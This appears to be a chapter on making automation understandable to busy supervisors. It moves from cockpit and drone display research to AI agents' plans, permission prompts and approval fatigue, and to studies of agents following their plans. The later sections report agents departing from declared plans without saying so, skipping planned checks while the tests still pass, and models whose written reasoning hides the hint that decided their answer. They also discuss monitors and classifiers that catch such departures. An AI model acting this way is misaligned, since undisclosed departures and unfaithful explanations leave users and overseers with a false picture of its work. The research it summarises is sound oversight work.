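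I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

X is the full situation, Z is the label on the display, and Y is what the person needs to predict. I(Y;Z) is how much information the label gives about Y, and I(X;Z) is the label's complexity, meaning how much detail about the situation it carries. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. β is the penalty per bit of complexity, so a designer would set it higher for busier people.

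Suppose an uncrewed boat meets four sea conditions equally often. It arrives late on 5 percent of trips in calm water, 15 percent in a light swell, 85 percent in rough water and 95 percent in a storm. Its supervisor needs to predict whether it will be late. With β at 0.1, some possible sets of labels score as follows:

| Labels on the display | Complexity | Information about lateness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
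| None | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| All four conditions | 2 bits | 0.55 bits | 0.35 |
| "Calm or light swell" and "rough or storm" | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.43 |
| "Calm or rough" and "light swell or storm" | 1 bit | 0.01 bits | −0.09 |

The third column comes from the standard formula for uncertainty about an event with probability p:

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The boat is late on half of all trips, so without a label there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will be late. With the labels in the third row, the boat is late on either 10 or 90 percent of trips, depending on the label. This lowers the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the labels provide 0.53 bits of information. Naming all four conditions doubles the complexity but adds only 0.02 bits, so it would be the better choice only if β were below about 0.02. The labels in the last row are as simple as those in the third but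 almost useless, because each combines a condition where the boat is usually on time with one where it is usually late.

*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) tested whether these quantities match what people experience. Participants had to understand a reward function, the rule that determines what an automated agent tries to achieve. In one experiment, the function gave each square of a five-by-five grid a reward between −1 and 1. Participants saw a coloured map that merged the squares into one to eight regions. Some maps grouped squares by an irrelevant feature, such as their column, so that the researchers could vary a map's accuracy separately from its complexity.

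Participants then ranked features of the reward function by importance, traced the path they thought would collect the most reward, and rated their workload on the NASA-TLX. The researchers measured each map's distortion, which is the average squared error of the best possible predictions from that map. They preferred distortion to bits of information because it gives large errors more weight than small ones.

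Distortion predicted understanding very well. Its correlation with the ranking scores was −0.83 when the rewards were random and −0.97 when they changed smoothly from square to square (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Complexity predicted workload less well, with a correlation of 0.53 for the random grid and a non-significant 0.23 for the smooth one. In a second experiment, which used colours instead of locations, neither workload correlation was significant by itself. However, when the researchers pooled the data within each experiment and allowed for differences between participants, more complex maps went with higher workload in both experiments.

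In the second experiment, more accurate maps did not significantly improve the paths that people chose. One likely reason is that the map was separate from the grid where participants drew their path, so they had to translate from one to the other. A compressed message can save reading time, but people lose some of that time if they have to work out how the message applies to their task.

Compression also depends on the designer knowing what people need to predict. Merging "rough" and "storm" works well for a supervisor who only wants to know whether the boat will be late, but not for one who must decide whether to call it back before it sinks. Sanneman and colleagues also worked from the true reward function, and their exact method slows considerably as the number of situations grows.

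### Letting the system adjust the detail

People are busier at some times than at others, so a fixed level of compression may not always suit them. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a system that estimates a person's trust and workload and adjusts the display to match.

The participants searched 15 simulated buildings per mission, as fast as they could. Gunmen were present in half the buildings. Before each search, a robot surveyed the building and recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70 percent of the time. The participants then chose which armour to wear. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds.

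The robot's report had three levels of transparency. The lowest gave its finding and recommendation, the medium added a bar showing how much danger its sensors had detected, and the highest also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

The value of those images depends on the recommendation. If the robot recommends light armour, there is a 30 percent chance that gunmen are present. Following the advice takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, so someone with no other information should ignore it and wear heavy armour, which takes 7 seconds. If the images always revealed the truth, the average would fall to 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 seconds, so studying them would save time only if it took less than 2.8 seconds. If the robot recommends heavy armour, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.2 seconds.

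The system can't observe trust or workload directly, so Akash and colleagues used a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions when the true state is hidden. It has the following parts:

- **Hidden states:** trust is low or high, and workload is low or high, which makes four combinations.
- **Observations:** whether the person follows the recommendation, and how long they take to respond.
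- **Influences on the states:** the recommendation, whether the previous one was right, and the level of transparency. The system controls only the transparency.
- **Reward:** the time lost through the choice of armour and the time taken to respond, both counted as negative seconds.

After each response, the system updates the probability of each state. It multiplies the chance that the person would have moved into that state by the chance that someone in that state would respond as they did, then scales the results to add up to 1. For example, a response in under about 1.2 seconds points towards low workload. The system then chooses the transparency with the best expected reward over the coming buildings, where:

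total reward = ζ × armour reward + (1 − ζ) × response-time reward

A second lost through the choice of armour counts as much as a second spent deciding when ζ = 0.5, and 19 times as much when ζ = 0.95.

The researchers estimated the model's probabilities from 196 people who each used all three displays. In most situations, the highest transparency was the most likely to move someone from high trust to low trust. This drop in trust can be useful, because the images let people see when the robot is wrong. High workload was more likely to persist with the lowest transparency than with the medium level, perhaps because people had too little information to decide.

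The resulting system never showed the images at ζ = 0.5. At 0.91 and 0.95, it showed them when it estimated a very high probability that the person's trust was high and might lead them to follow bad advice.

The researchers then tested these three settings on 197 more people. With fixed displays, people made the best armour choices at the highest transparency and responded faster at the two lower levels. The adaptive versions fell between the highest and lowest fixed levels on both measures. At ζ = 0.91, people made better armour choices than with the fixed medium display but took longer to respond.

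This lets designers choose a compromise, but it doesn't show that adapting to the individual helped. Switching between high and low transparency at random might also produce intermediate results, and the study did not include this comparison.

The estimates of trust and workload are also crude. In the fitted model, people with low trust reject the advice more than 99 percent of the time and people with high trust accept it about 98 percent of the time, so "trust" means little more than agreement. A slow response might mean that someone is overloaded, but they might also be careful or have been interrupted. The researchers fitted the model to people whose display stayed the same throughout each mission, so it doesn't account for any effort caused by switching. A display that changes by itself also has modes, and a supervisor may not know whether a missing picture means that there is no danger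 or that the system has hidden it because it estimates that their workload is too high.

### Letting the person choose

People know things about their own workload that a computer can't infer from their response times. Vogl and colleagues recommended letting Army pilots call up a workload panel when they wanted it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students.

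The task was much like the group's earlier one with two uncrewed vehicles, but the decision aid was right 80 percent of the time. Students completed 50 missions with the simpler display, 50 with the fuller one that included the aid's calculations, and 50 in which they could choose between the two. Asking for the fuller display had no drawback, because it appeared without delay and didn't clutter the screen.

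Even so, students chose the fuller display for only 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second. Of the 88 students in the second experiment, 21 never asked for it and 12 asked for it every time.

Students were no more accurate when they could choose a display than when they were given either fixed one. In the first experiment, they accepted 91 percent of correct advice when they could choose, 92 percent with the fuller display and 88 percent with the simpler one. The displays did not significantly affect how often they rejected faulty advice. Students rated their workload higher when they had to choose than when the system chose for them, but this did not happen in the second experiment.

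Students in the first experiment tended to choose the fuller display for missions that looked harder. They rated each mission's difficulty beforehand, and the average was 5.5 out of 10 for missions where they then chose the fuller display and 3.9 for the others. But the difficulty of a mission is a poor guide to whether the aid has made a mistake on it. If the aid overlooks rain on an easy mission, the student has no particular reason to ask how it calculated the score. Students also asked for the fuller display about as often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus as when it would cost them less.

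These experiments were not an ideal test because the fixed fuller display did not significantly improve overall accuracy either, so even choosing well between the displays could have brought little benefit. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined the two experiments with four earlier ones, the fixed fuller display led to faster, more accurate decisions and lower workload than the simpler one. Accuracy improved because people accepted more correct advice rather than because they rejected more faulty advice. For this task, designers would do better to show the fuller display all the time.

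Letting people request information may be more useful when the alternative is tedious. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which one group could request information and another had to step through all of it in a fixed order. The first group requested information on 68 percent of trials. They decided faster than the second group and reported more trust, with about the same accuracy.

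### Using touch and peripheral vision

All the methods so far assume the person is looking at the display. According to AeroSafety World (2008), Boeing researchers found that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of mode changes, even though a green box briefly highlights each one. Pilots already use their central vision for most of their instruments, so another small visual signal competes with those instruments for attention.

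In *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, Sarter recommends spreading signals across the senses. This follows from multiple-resource theory, which holds that people can share their attention between two tasks more easily if the tasks use different senses. In this view, a good signal is one that people can notice and roughly understand without turning away from their work.

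Sarter and Aaron Sklar tested vibration in an experiment published in 1999. Twenty-one flight instructors flew a simulated airliner while its automation sometimes changed mode unexpectedly. A third had only the usual visual display, a third had only a small vibrating device on the wrist, and a third had both. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that pilots with only the visual display noticed 83 percent of the changes, while both groups with vibration noticed nearly all of them. Pilots with vibration responded to one type of event in about two seconds instead of five, and to most others about one second faster.

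The advantage was largest when pilots were busy managing the automation, and the vibration did not make them worse at following the flight path or spotting other aircraft. Pilots in the experiment knew they had to report mode changes. On an ordinary flight they would probably miss more of these changes, as the Boeing figures suggest, so vibration might help even more there.

Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Peripheral visual feedback*, tested two signals at the edge of the pilot's vision: a more noticeable version of the usual mode display and a strip of light along the bottom of the screens. With either signal, pilots detected more changes and responded faster than with the usual display, and neither signal interfered more with other visual tasks. But Sarter notes that pilots still missed many changes. A follow-up study found that people are much worse at noticing such signals against a moving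 background of similar colours, which modern cockpit screens usually have.

Making a visual signal impossible to miss can also make it intrusive. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* compared five ways to draw a controller's attention to an aircraft on a large screen. Movement worked better than colour. Controllers missed no notifications when the software drew a pulsating box or concentric circles around the aircraft or changed the opacity of the background, but the circles and the background change were intrusive.

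Touch and peripheral vision can carry only simple messages. In the vibration experiment, a buzz on the inner wrist meant one kind of mode change and one on the outer wrist meant another. Pilots confused the two in only 7 of 168 cases. With the peripheral displays, which used different colours, they misidentified only 1 of 576 changes. But a typical airliner has about 25 modes, so two kinds of buzz can help a pilot notice a change, but the pilot still has to look at the screen to find out exactly what has changed.

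A signal could also indicate how urgently the person needs to look. Sarter describes alarms that distinguish between a possible, a probable and a certain failure. When people are very busy, these alarms are better than on/off alarms at helping them decide whether to interrupt their work.

Vibration also has physical limits. Pilots sometimes missed it while using the arm on which they wore the device, and the aircraft's own vibration could mask it. It may also add little when people have attention to spare. In *Use of Tactile Alerts in Urban Air Mobility Vehicles* (Haneji, Leung and colleagues, 2023), ten people, mostly novices, monitored a simulated air taxi that sometimes strayed from its route. They began to correct its course after an average of 2.4 seconds without vibration and 0.6 to 1.2 seconds with it, depending on the version, but the difference was not significant. Participants had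 nothing else to do, and they could often see the vehicle leaving its route before the vibration began, three seconds after it started to stray.

### Moving the exchange to a quieter time

People often most need an explanation of the automation's actions when they have the least time to listen. In 2018 Christopher Miller, who studies how people delegate work to automation, argued that much of the explanation could take place before or after the work. He calls this "displaced transparency".

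In one of Miller's examples, a supervisor and an uncrewed vehicle agree on a plan for a reconnaissance mission. The vehicle will travel for an hour, then search for an hour. If it has found a target by then, it will watch the target for another hour. Otherwise, it will head for the exit. Forty-five minutes into the mission, the supervisor knows without any message that the vehicle should be travelling, that it is doing so to reach the search area, and that it will start searching in 15 minutes. These are the plan, the reasoning and the projection that a transparent display would provide.

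The plan also shortens later messages. If the vehicle sends only "monitoring" after two hours, the supervisor can infer that it has found a target, why it is staying and roughly when it will leave. A supervisor who hadn't seen the plan would need to be told all of this. Miller draws on the idea that people need explanations mainly when their mental models differ. Planning aligns these models before the mission, and a debriefing afterwards reveals differences that could cause trouble on the next one.

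There is good evidence that debriefings help people. Miller cites a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, covering 46 samples and 2,136 people, which found that debriefings improved effectiveness by about 25 percent on average. Effective human teams also often talk less while they work. But Miller had not tested whether planning and debriefing with a machine can replace a live explanation. When people plan together, much of what they learn is what the others would do if the plan failed. A machine may follow an agreed plan without being able to discuss that.

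The supervisor of six vehicles dealt with 120 plan changes an hour at about 18 seconds each, or 36 minutes in all. Suppose the supervisor and the vehicles had agreed beforehand on what to do in 80 percent of these cases. Each message about those changes would take only 8 seconds: one to notice it, two to read it and five to find one's place again. The total would fall to 20 minutes. But if a storm disrupted the plan so badly that it covered only 20 percent of the changes, the total would rise to 32 minutes, so planning would save the least time when the supervisor was busiest.

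Sarter similarly says that pilots can plan for many demands on their attention because these come at the same stage of every flight, but that they also have to deal with demands nobody anticipated.

Miller argues that a shared plan makes even surprises easier to explain. If a fuel leak forces the vehicle to stop watching its target, the supervisor already knows roughly where it is, how far it is from home and which goal it will have to abandon, so the vehicle needs to report only the leak and the remaining fuel. The argument is convincing when the vehicle detects the problem and can still communicate.

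The case for relying on a plan is weaker when contact is lost, as with the silent aircraft that controllers discussed in Dekker and Woods's study. A flight plan then helps only if it includes what to do without a radio. A plan can also make an undetected fault look like success, as it did on the *Royal Majesty*.

A vehicle with an agreed plan should still send brief, regular reports to show that it is following the plan, such as its position and remaining fuel. The supervisor can compare these with the expected values at a glance. If the vehicle misses a report, the supervisor knows to investigate.

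Designers can also postpone messages by seconds or minutes instead of hours. Sarter describes an experiment by McFarlane that compared four ways to time an interruption. When people could negotiate the timing, they were most accurate on their continuous task, but they risked leaving the interruption too long. Immediate interruptions got a prompt response but caused more mistakes in the work they interrupted. A designer can therefore hold an arrival time until the person pauses, but must immediately show a warning that the autopilot is about to reach its limit.

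The five methods reduce different costs, so a designer can combine them:

| Method | Cost it mainly reduces | Cost it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the message | Reading | Working out how the summary applies to the task, and checking what it leaves out |
| Let the system adjust the detail | Reading details that are unlikely to improve the decision | Noticing that the display has changed and working out why |
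| Let the person choose the detail | Reading details the person doesn't want | Deciding whether to ask, and mistakes on cases that look easy |
| Use touch or peripheral vision | Noticing a change while looking elsewhere | Unnecessary interruptions, if the signals are too frequent or intrusive |
| Move the exchange to a quieter time | Reading and combining information during busy periods | Time for planning and debriefing, plus a full explanation when something unplanned happens |

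## Plans and progress reports from AI agents

Christopher Miller proposed that people and machines should agree on a plan before work begins, and AI agents now commonly do this with their users. These agents run on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. They use software tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a spreadsheet, and may work on one request for hours.

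Suppose a clinic has to close on Friday, and its manager asks an agent to move that day's 40 appointments. The agent can keep the manager informed in several ways:

| Form | What the manager might see | How far ahead it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for approval | "Find free slots next week, text the patients, update the calendar" | The whole task |
| Live task list | Finding slots: done. Texting patients: in progress. Updating the calendar: pending | The whole task, with a record of finished steps |
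| Progress message | "12 patients have replied" | Usually no further than the present |
| Permission prompt | "Send this text to 40 patients?" | One action |

*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes the "plan mode" in coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agent first reads the project's files and traces how the parts connect, then drafts a plan of which files it will change and how. The developer can ask for revisions before the agent edits anything. A separate setting controls permission prompts. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a manual mode, in which the user reviews every action, and other modes that allow some actions without asking. Users can also add rules that approve or block particular tools in advance.

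*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan mode that Microsoft has since added to Excel Copilot. Its task list marks each step as pending, in progress or done. The "in progress" label matters because the agent often makes several edits for one step, and a half-built table could otherwise look like a mistake.

These plans resemble the projected flight paths in a cockpit, but they are produced differently. Cockpit software projects a path by running the autopilot's own rules forward, whereas a language model writes its plan as text. The model then chooses its actions one at a time, working from text that includes the plan among many other things, so its actions are not guaranteed to match the plan. The manager may therefore be surprised either because the plan was wrong or because the agent didn't follow it.

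### Plausible plans and misplaced trust

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell a good plan from a flawed one. In the study, 248 participants worked with an agent on six simulated errands. Some participants could edit the agent's plan and others had to accept it. Some could also approve or correct each action as it came up, while for others the agent carried out the plan by itself. Before the agent started, participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome.

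Three of the six plans were flawed. The table shows how many of the people who couldn't edit the plans trusted them, worked out from the published averages, and how often the agent succeeded with no human involvement at all:

| Errand | Agent's plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
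| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 96% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 85% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted the flawed plans exactly as much as the correct ones, at 87 percent.

The currency plan had a flaw that a careful reader could miss. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The wording seemed fine, but the agent took only one action per step, so it always left out one transaction. To spot the problem, people needed a mental model of how the agent would carry out the plan, and a short tutorial had apparently not given them a usable one.

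He and colleagues counted anyone who trusted a flawed plan as having misplaced trust. That seems too harsh for the credit card task, where the agent usually got the right result anyway. Their measure seems too lenient for the trip to Japan, where trust counted as well placed because the plan was correct, although it nearly always led to a wrong result. When the agent had to choose an itinerary, it usually picked one that didn't match the request.

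Letting people edit the plans didn't help much. When people could edit the currency plan, the agent completed the errand correctly 10 to 13 percent of the time, up from zero. But people also damaged plans that were already correct, perhaps because having editing tools made them feel they ought to change something. With no checks during execution, success with the alarms fell from 95 percent to 75 percent.

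Approving each action raised success on the Japan trip from 6 to 23 percent, because people could reject a bad itinerary when they saw it. It didn't help with the currency exchange when people couldn't edit the plan, because the missing transaction never came up for approval. Across all six errands, neither planning with the agent nor approving its actions reliably improved the results. Planning with the agent also made the work more mentally demanding, more rushed and more frustrating.

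The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long obsolete, so its success rates don't show how well current agents perform. The finding about trust may still apply. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but it probably also writes more convincing plans, and people have less reason to check carefully for mistakes they rarely see.

### Writing the plan together

Editing a plan should help most when the user knows something the agent doesn't. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent might sensibly plan to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it.

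Magentic-UI is a research system from Microsoft that shows its plan as a list of editable steps and waits for the user to accept it. A progress bar tracks the steps, and the user can pause the agent or take over its browser. In one test, the system correctly answered 30 percent of 162 difficult questions by itself and 52 percent with help from a simulated user. The simulated user was a second language model with access to a human-written solution for each question, which real users seldom have.

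Twelve real users then ran three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium tickets. Seven edited plans, mostly to add their own preferences. Five complained that the plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step, which was also the problem with the currency plan. Three were disappointed that the agent didn't act on their changes, and an editable plan gives people directability only if the agent does.

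*Cocoa* (2024) describes a system in which people can also assign steps to themselves. A researcher might have the agent search for papers but choose the most important ones themselves. The agent pauses when it reaches the researcher's step. If the researcher changes one step so much that later steps no longer make sense, the system rewrites those later steps.

Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface on unfinished questions from their own projects. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed with Cocoa and reassigned 15. They rated Cocoa easier to steer than the chat (a median of 4 out of 5, against 3) and about as easy to use. They spent 34 percent of the session just looking over the agent's output, compared with 54 percent with the chat. These differences can't be attributed to the plan alone, because Cocoa also let people correct the result of each step before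 the next one began.

The spreadsheet study by Kumar and colleagues compared an agent that planned first with one that started work immediately. Twenty-four people each used both agents for tasks such as building a household budget or choosing a holiday from a large table. The planning agent asked questions, then wrote a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps.

The agent's questions seem to have helped more than its plan. On average, people stated 4.1 requirements when answering the questions and only 0.7 after reading the plan. Ten of the 24 people changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly, although 14 said they liked being able to. With the planning agent, people went through fewer rounds of corrections afterwards (1.4 against 2.2) but took longer overall (10.4 minutes against 8.8). Most people preferred the planning agent, but the finished spreadsheets had much the same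 contents.

So a plan can be useful even if nobody edits it, because the agent has to find out what the user wants in order to write it. The agent learns about the user this way, but the study didn't test whether the plan helped anyone predict what the agent would do.

Felder and colleagues tried to make an agent's plan easier to question. Their system, Waypoint, lists the agent's assumptions separately and marks whether each one rests on evidence from the project's files, an outside source or nothing. It also shows which alternatives the agent rejected and which sources it couldn't reach. Each stage of the plan ends with checks, such as a test the agent must run and the result it should get. Details that only the agent needs are collapsed.

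Sixteen developers planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex:

| | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Requests for tests, checks or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Requests to change how the plan was presented | 7 | 12 |
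| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Developers using Waypoint spent more of their effort on the substance of the plan and felt more in control. Reviewing took more than twice as long, but their workload ratings didn't differ significantly. They were also more willing to hand over the work, although they did no better on a three-question quiz about the plan and the project. Such a short quiz can easily miss a real improvement in understanding, and the developers did have more evidence to rely on. Still, greater willingness to hand over work is a risky goal when people are already inclined to trust plans.

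### How much people read

Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed 10 people who use coding agents at work. Six skimmed plans, limited their time on them or approved them with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One would read a page at most. Another spent under five minutes on a plan but inspected the resulting code line by line.

People who use agents for writing also differ in how they use the plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports on 12 people whose assistant showed them a plan and then a draft. Four started with the plan, five focused on the draft, and three went back to the plan only when they needed it.

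Skipping the plan and checking the result makes sense when the result is easy to undo, such as code a developer can throw away. The clinic manager can't recall 40 text messages, so for that step the plan or the permission prompt is the last chance to catch a mistake.

Unlike plans, permission prompts are short and specific, but there are a great many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" gradually stop paying close attention to what they are approving. One developer whom Felder and colleagues interviewed described having learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

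Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This rate doesn't prove much by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent of commands if one in 200 were dangerous.

In a more informative test, testers stopped only 143 (13.6 percent) of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous, according to the software site Hyrax, which relays Anthropic's figures. They stopped about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent once they had seen 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89 percent of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline.

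In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for most of its subscribers. The company has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt less, and testers may be less careful with a practice project than with their own files. Still, the gap between 14 and 89 percent is so large that these two concerns are unlikely to explain all of it.

Automatic review is a form of management by exception. Like other forms, it leaves users with more to catch up on when something goes wrong, because they have heard only about blocked commands.

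Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 percent of plans, and concludes that developers read plans carefully. They may, but people may also reject a plan because it reminds them of something they forgot to ask for. The figure still suggests that people are much more willing to intervene when they see one plan than when they see the hundredth prompt.

Designers can also limit approval requests to consequential actions. In Magentic-UI, the developer labels each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, scrolling a page never does, and a language model decides the cases in between, such as clicking a button. The approval requests didn't always match what users wanted. Half of the 12 participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while those who discussed payments wanted to approve them. Three found it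 excessive to have to approve a change to the plan that they had asked for themselves.

### Whether agents follow their plans

An agent can depart from a plan for good reasons. If 12 of the clinic's patients have no mobile number, the agent should find another way to reach them. But it needs to tell the manager about the change, because anyone relying on the old plan will now expect the wrong actions.

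Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 attempts by a coding agent to fix faults in real software, using four language models. The agent's instructions contained a standard plan: find the faulty code, reproduce the fault, patch it and validate the patch. The researchers scored each attempt from 0 to 1:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the planned stages that the agent carried out at all. Order is the share it began in the right sequence. Fidelity falls below 1 if the agent adds kinds of work that aren't in the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has carried out two of the four stages in the right order and added nothing, so it scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity. Its compliance is about 0.63.

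The models departed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the fault. Devstral-small kept to the stages and their order but added a lot of other work. Compliance was higher in successful attempts, though this may be partly because agents have fewer reasons to depart from the plan on easier problems. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved results, which suggests that agents partly lose track of a plan as other text accumulates.

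In that study, people wrote the plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, studied agents that wrote their own plans, which are closer to what a user sees in plan mode. Three models worked on four sets of tasks, including using websites, repairing software and finding objects in a simulated house. The researchers counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out every step they could check, in order, even if it took other actions in between.

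Agents followed between 12 and 68 percent of their plans, depending on the model and the tasks. They followed longer plans much less often. On one set of web tasks, the model Qwen3.6 followed 59 percent of plans with four or five steps, 18 percent of those with eight to ten, and 5 percent of longer ones.

Some of this decline occurs because each added step is another chance for the agent to depart from the plan. If an agent has an 89 percent chance of keeping to each step, it will complete about 59 percent of plans with four or five steps, but about 35 percent of plans with nine. The actual figure for eight to ten steps was half that. Long plans are probably for harder tasks, where the agent runs into more surprises, and they also commit the agent to details it can't yet know.

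These were fairly small or inexpensive models, and the strongest agents may do better. The Waypoint study used newer ones, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to test a narrower question, whether agents follow the requests that developers add while reviewing a plan. Felder and colleagues had the agents carry out all 32 accepted plans. The agents followed 31 of 33 added requests with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with ordinary plan mode.

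Most of the broken commitments in ordinary plan mode concerned tests, final checks or the order of delivery, rather than what the software should do. In one case, the last step of the plan was to compare the finished work against every requirement, and the agent never did so. Waypoint told its agents to run each check and record the evidence, which probably explains some of the difference, but the two groups of commitments also differed.

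None of this showed up in the researchers' tests of the required behaviour. All 32 versions passed, including one where the agent had skipped the planned web and mobile changes.

### Explanations, self-predictions and internal states

Users can also ask an agent why it is doing something, or read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. This text has the same weakness as a plan. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested written reasoning by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In the remaining cases, a reader would have seen a sensible explanation that left out the deciding factor.

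The problem persists in more recent models. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what they are doing.

Language models can predict their own behaviour to a limited extent. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict simple properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions. A model did this better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that the first had some access to information about itself. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks, where users most need predictions.

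Another approach is to examine the agent's internal computations instead of relying on its own account. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Chung, Niekum and Krueger compared agents that learn by trial and error. Some planned explicitly, working through possible future moves before choosing one, while others had no separate planning stage. The researchers trained a second program to predict each agent's future actions, using either its internal state or its behavior in a learned simulation of its surroundings.

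The explicit plans were much more informative than the internal activity of the other agents. Action predictions based on the plans were also more robust than those based on the simulation when the model of the surroundings was poor. This makes sense because these agents used the plans to choose their moves. In that respect, such a plan is closer to an autopilot's projection than to a paragraph written for the user.

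Researchers later found plans inside systems that nobody had designed to plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They could read from its internal activity where it was going to move and push boxes, and when they altered that activity, its behaviour changed to match. That year, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a language model wrote rhyming verse, its internal activity often represented a rhyming word before it began the line. When they suppressed that word, the model ended the line differently.

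Altering the internal state and seeing the behaviour change is stronger evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the agent was using the plan. But the plans in these examples cover only a puzzle or a line of verse. An agent that spends three hours rescheduling appointments will react to replies that haven't arrived yet, and its current internal state can't contain those replies. The clinic manager also can't read neuron activity, so someone would have to turn it into a display and measure how often the display was wrong.

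### Making the plan more dependable

Software can make an agent follow its plan. Oota and colleagues built separate programs for different kinds of plan. One, for example, carries out a fixed list of steps, while another revises the remaining steps after each result. The language model chooses the kind of plan, and the program controls what happens next. When the agent was only given its own plan to read, the success rate was 48 percent on the household tasks and 36 percent on software repair. With the programs, the rates rose to 92 and 44 percent.

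Part of the gain may come from extra attempts, because the best program for the household tasks tried several plans and picked the most promising result. That works in a simulated house, but the clinic can't send its patients three different texts and keep the one that worked best. A fixed plan also causes problems when circumstances change, and a program that revises its plan has to tell the user.

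It is easier to guarantee what an agent won't do than what it will do. In early tests of the spreadsheet agent, Kumar and colleagues found that a single agent instructed to both plan and edit sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning. They split the work between two agents and gave the planning agent no editing tools, so users could be certain that nothing would change until they pressed the button. This guarantee holds however the rest of the system behaves, like the rule that keeps the hospital cart still while its drawer is in use.

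For some tasks, a conventional algorithm can compute the plan and leave only the conversation to a language model. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. If the parent asks how to find time to cook, the planning algorithm works out that dinner and the match conflict, and the language model explains that the parent would have to give up the match. The algorithm calculates the answer, but the language model could still mistranslate the question. This approach works only if someone has formally described the possible actions and goals, which is practical for a timetable but not for most of what people ask agents to do.

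When an agent can't be forced to follow its plan, software can watch for departures from it. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LivePlan, a monitor that checks each action the agent proposes before it runs. LivePlan uses fixed rules to look for skipped stages, repeated loops and long periods without progress. If the agent tries to submit a repair it hasn't validated, LivePlan blocks the action and advises the agent what to do instead. When the agent has only spent a long time searching, LivePlan adds advice and lets the agent continue.

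On one set of difficult repairs, LivePlan raised the success rate of an agent running on DeepSeek-V3 from 22 to 34 percent. With only ready-made advice, the rules raised it to 25 percent. Much of the benefit therefore came from having a stronger language model write advice for the particular problem.

LivePlan sends its corrections to the agent, not to a person. The same detector could alert the user, but in the experiments by Oota and colleagues, agents departed from their plans in 32 to 88 percent of runs, and an alert every time would soon be as easy to ignore as a permission prompt. It would be better to alert the user only when a departure affects something they asked for or can't undo. The clinic manager needs to know that the agent is about to phone patients instead of texting them, but not that it looked for free slots in a different order.

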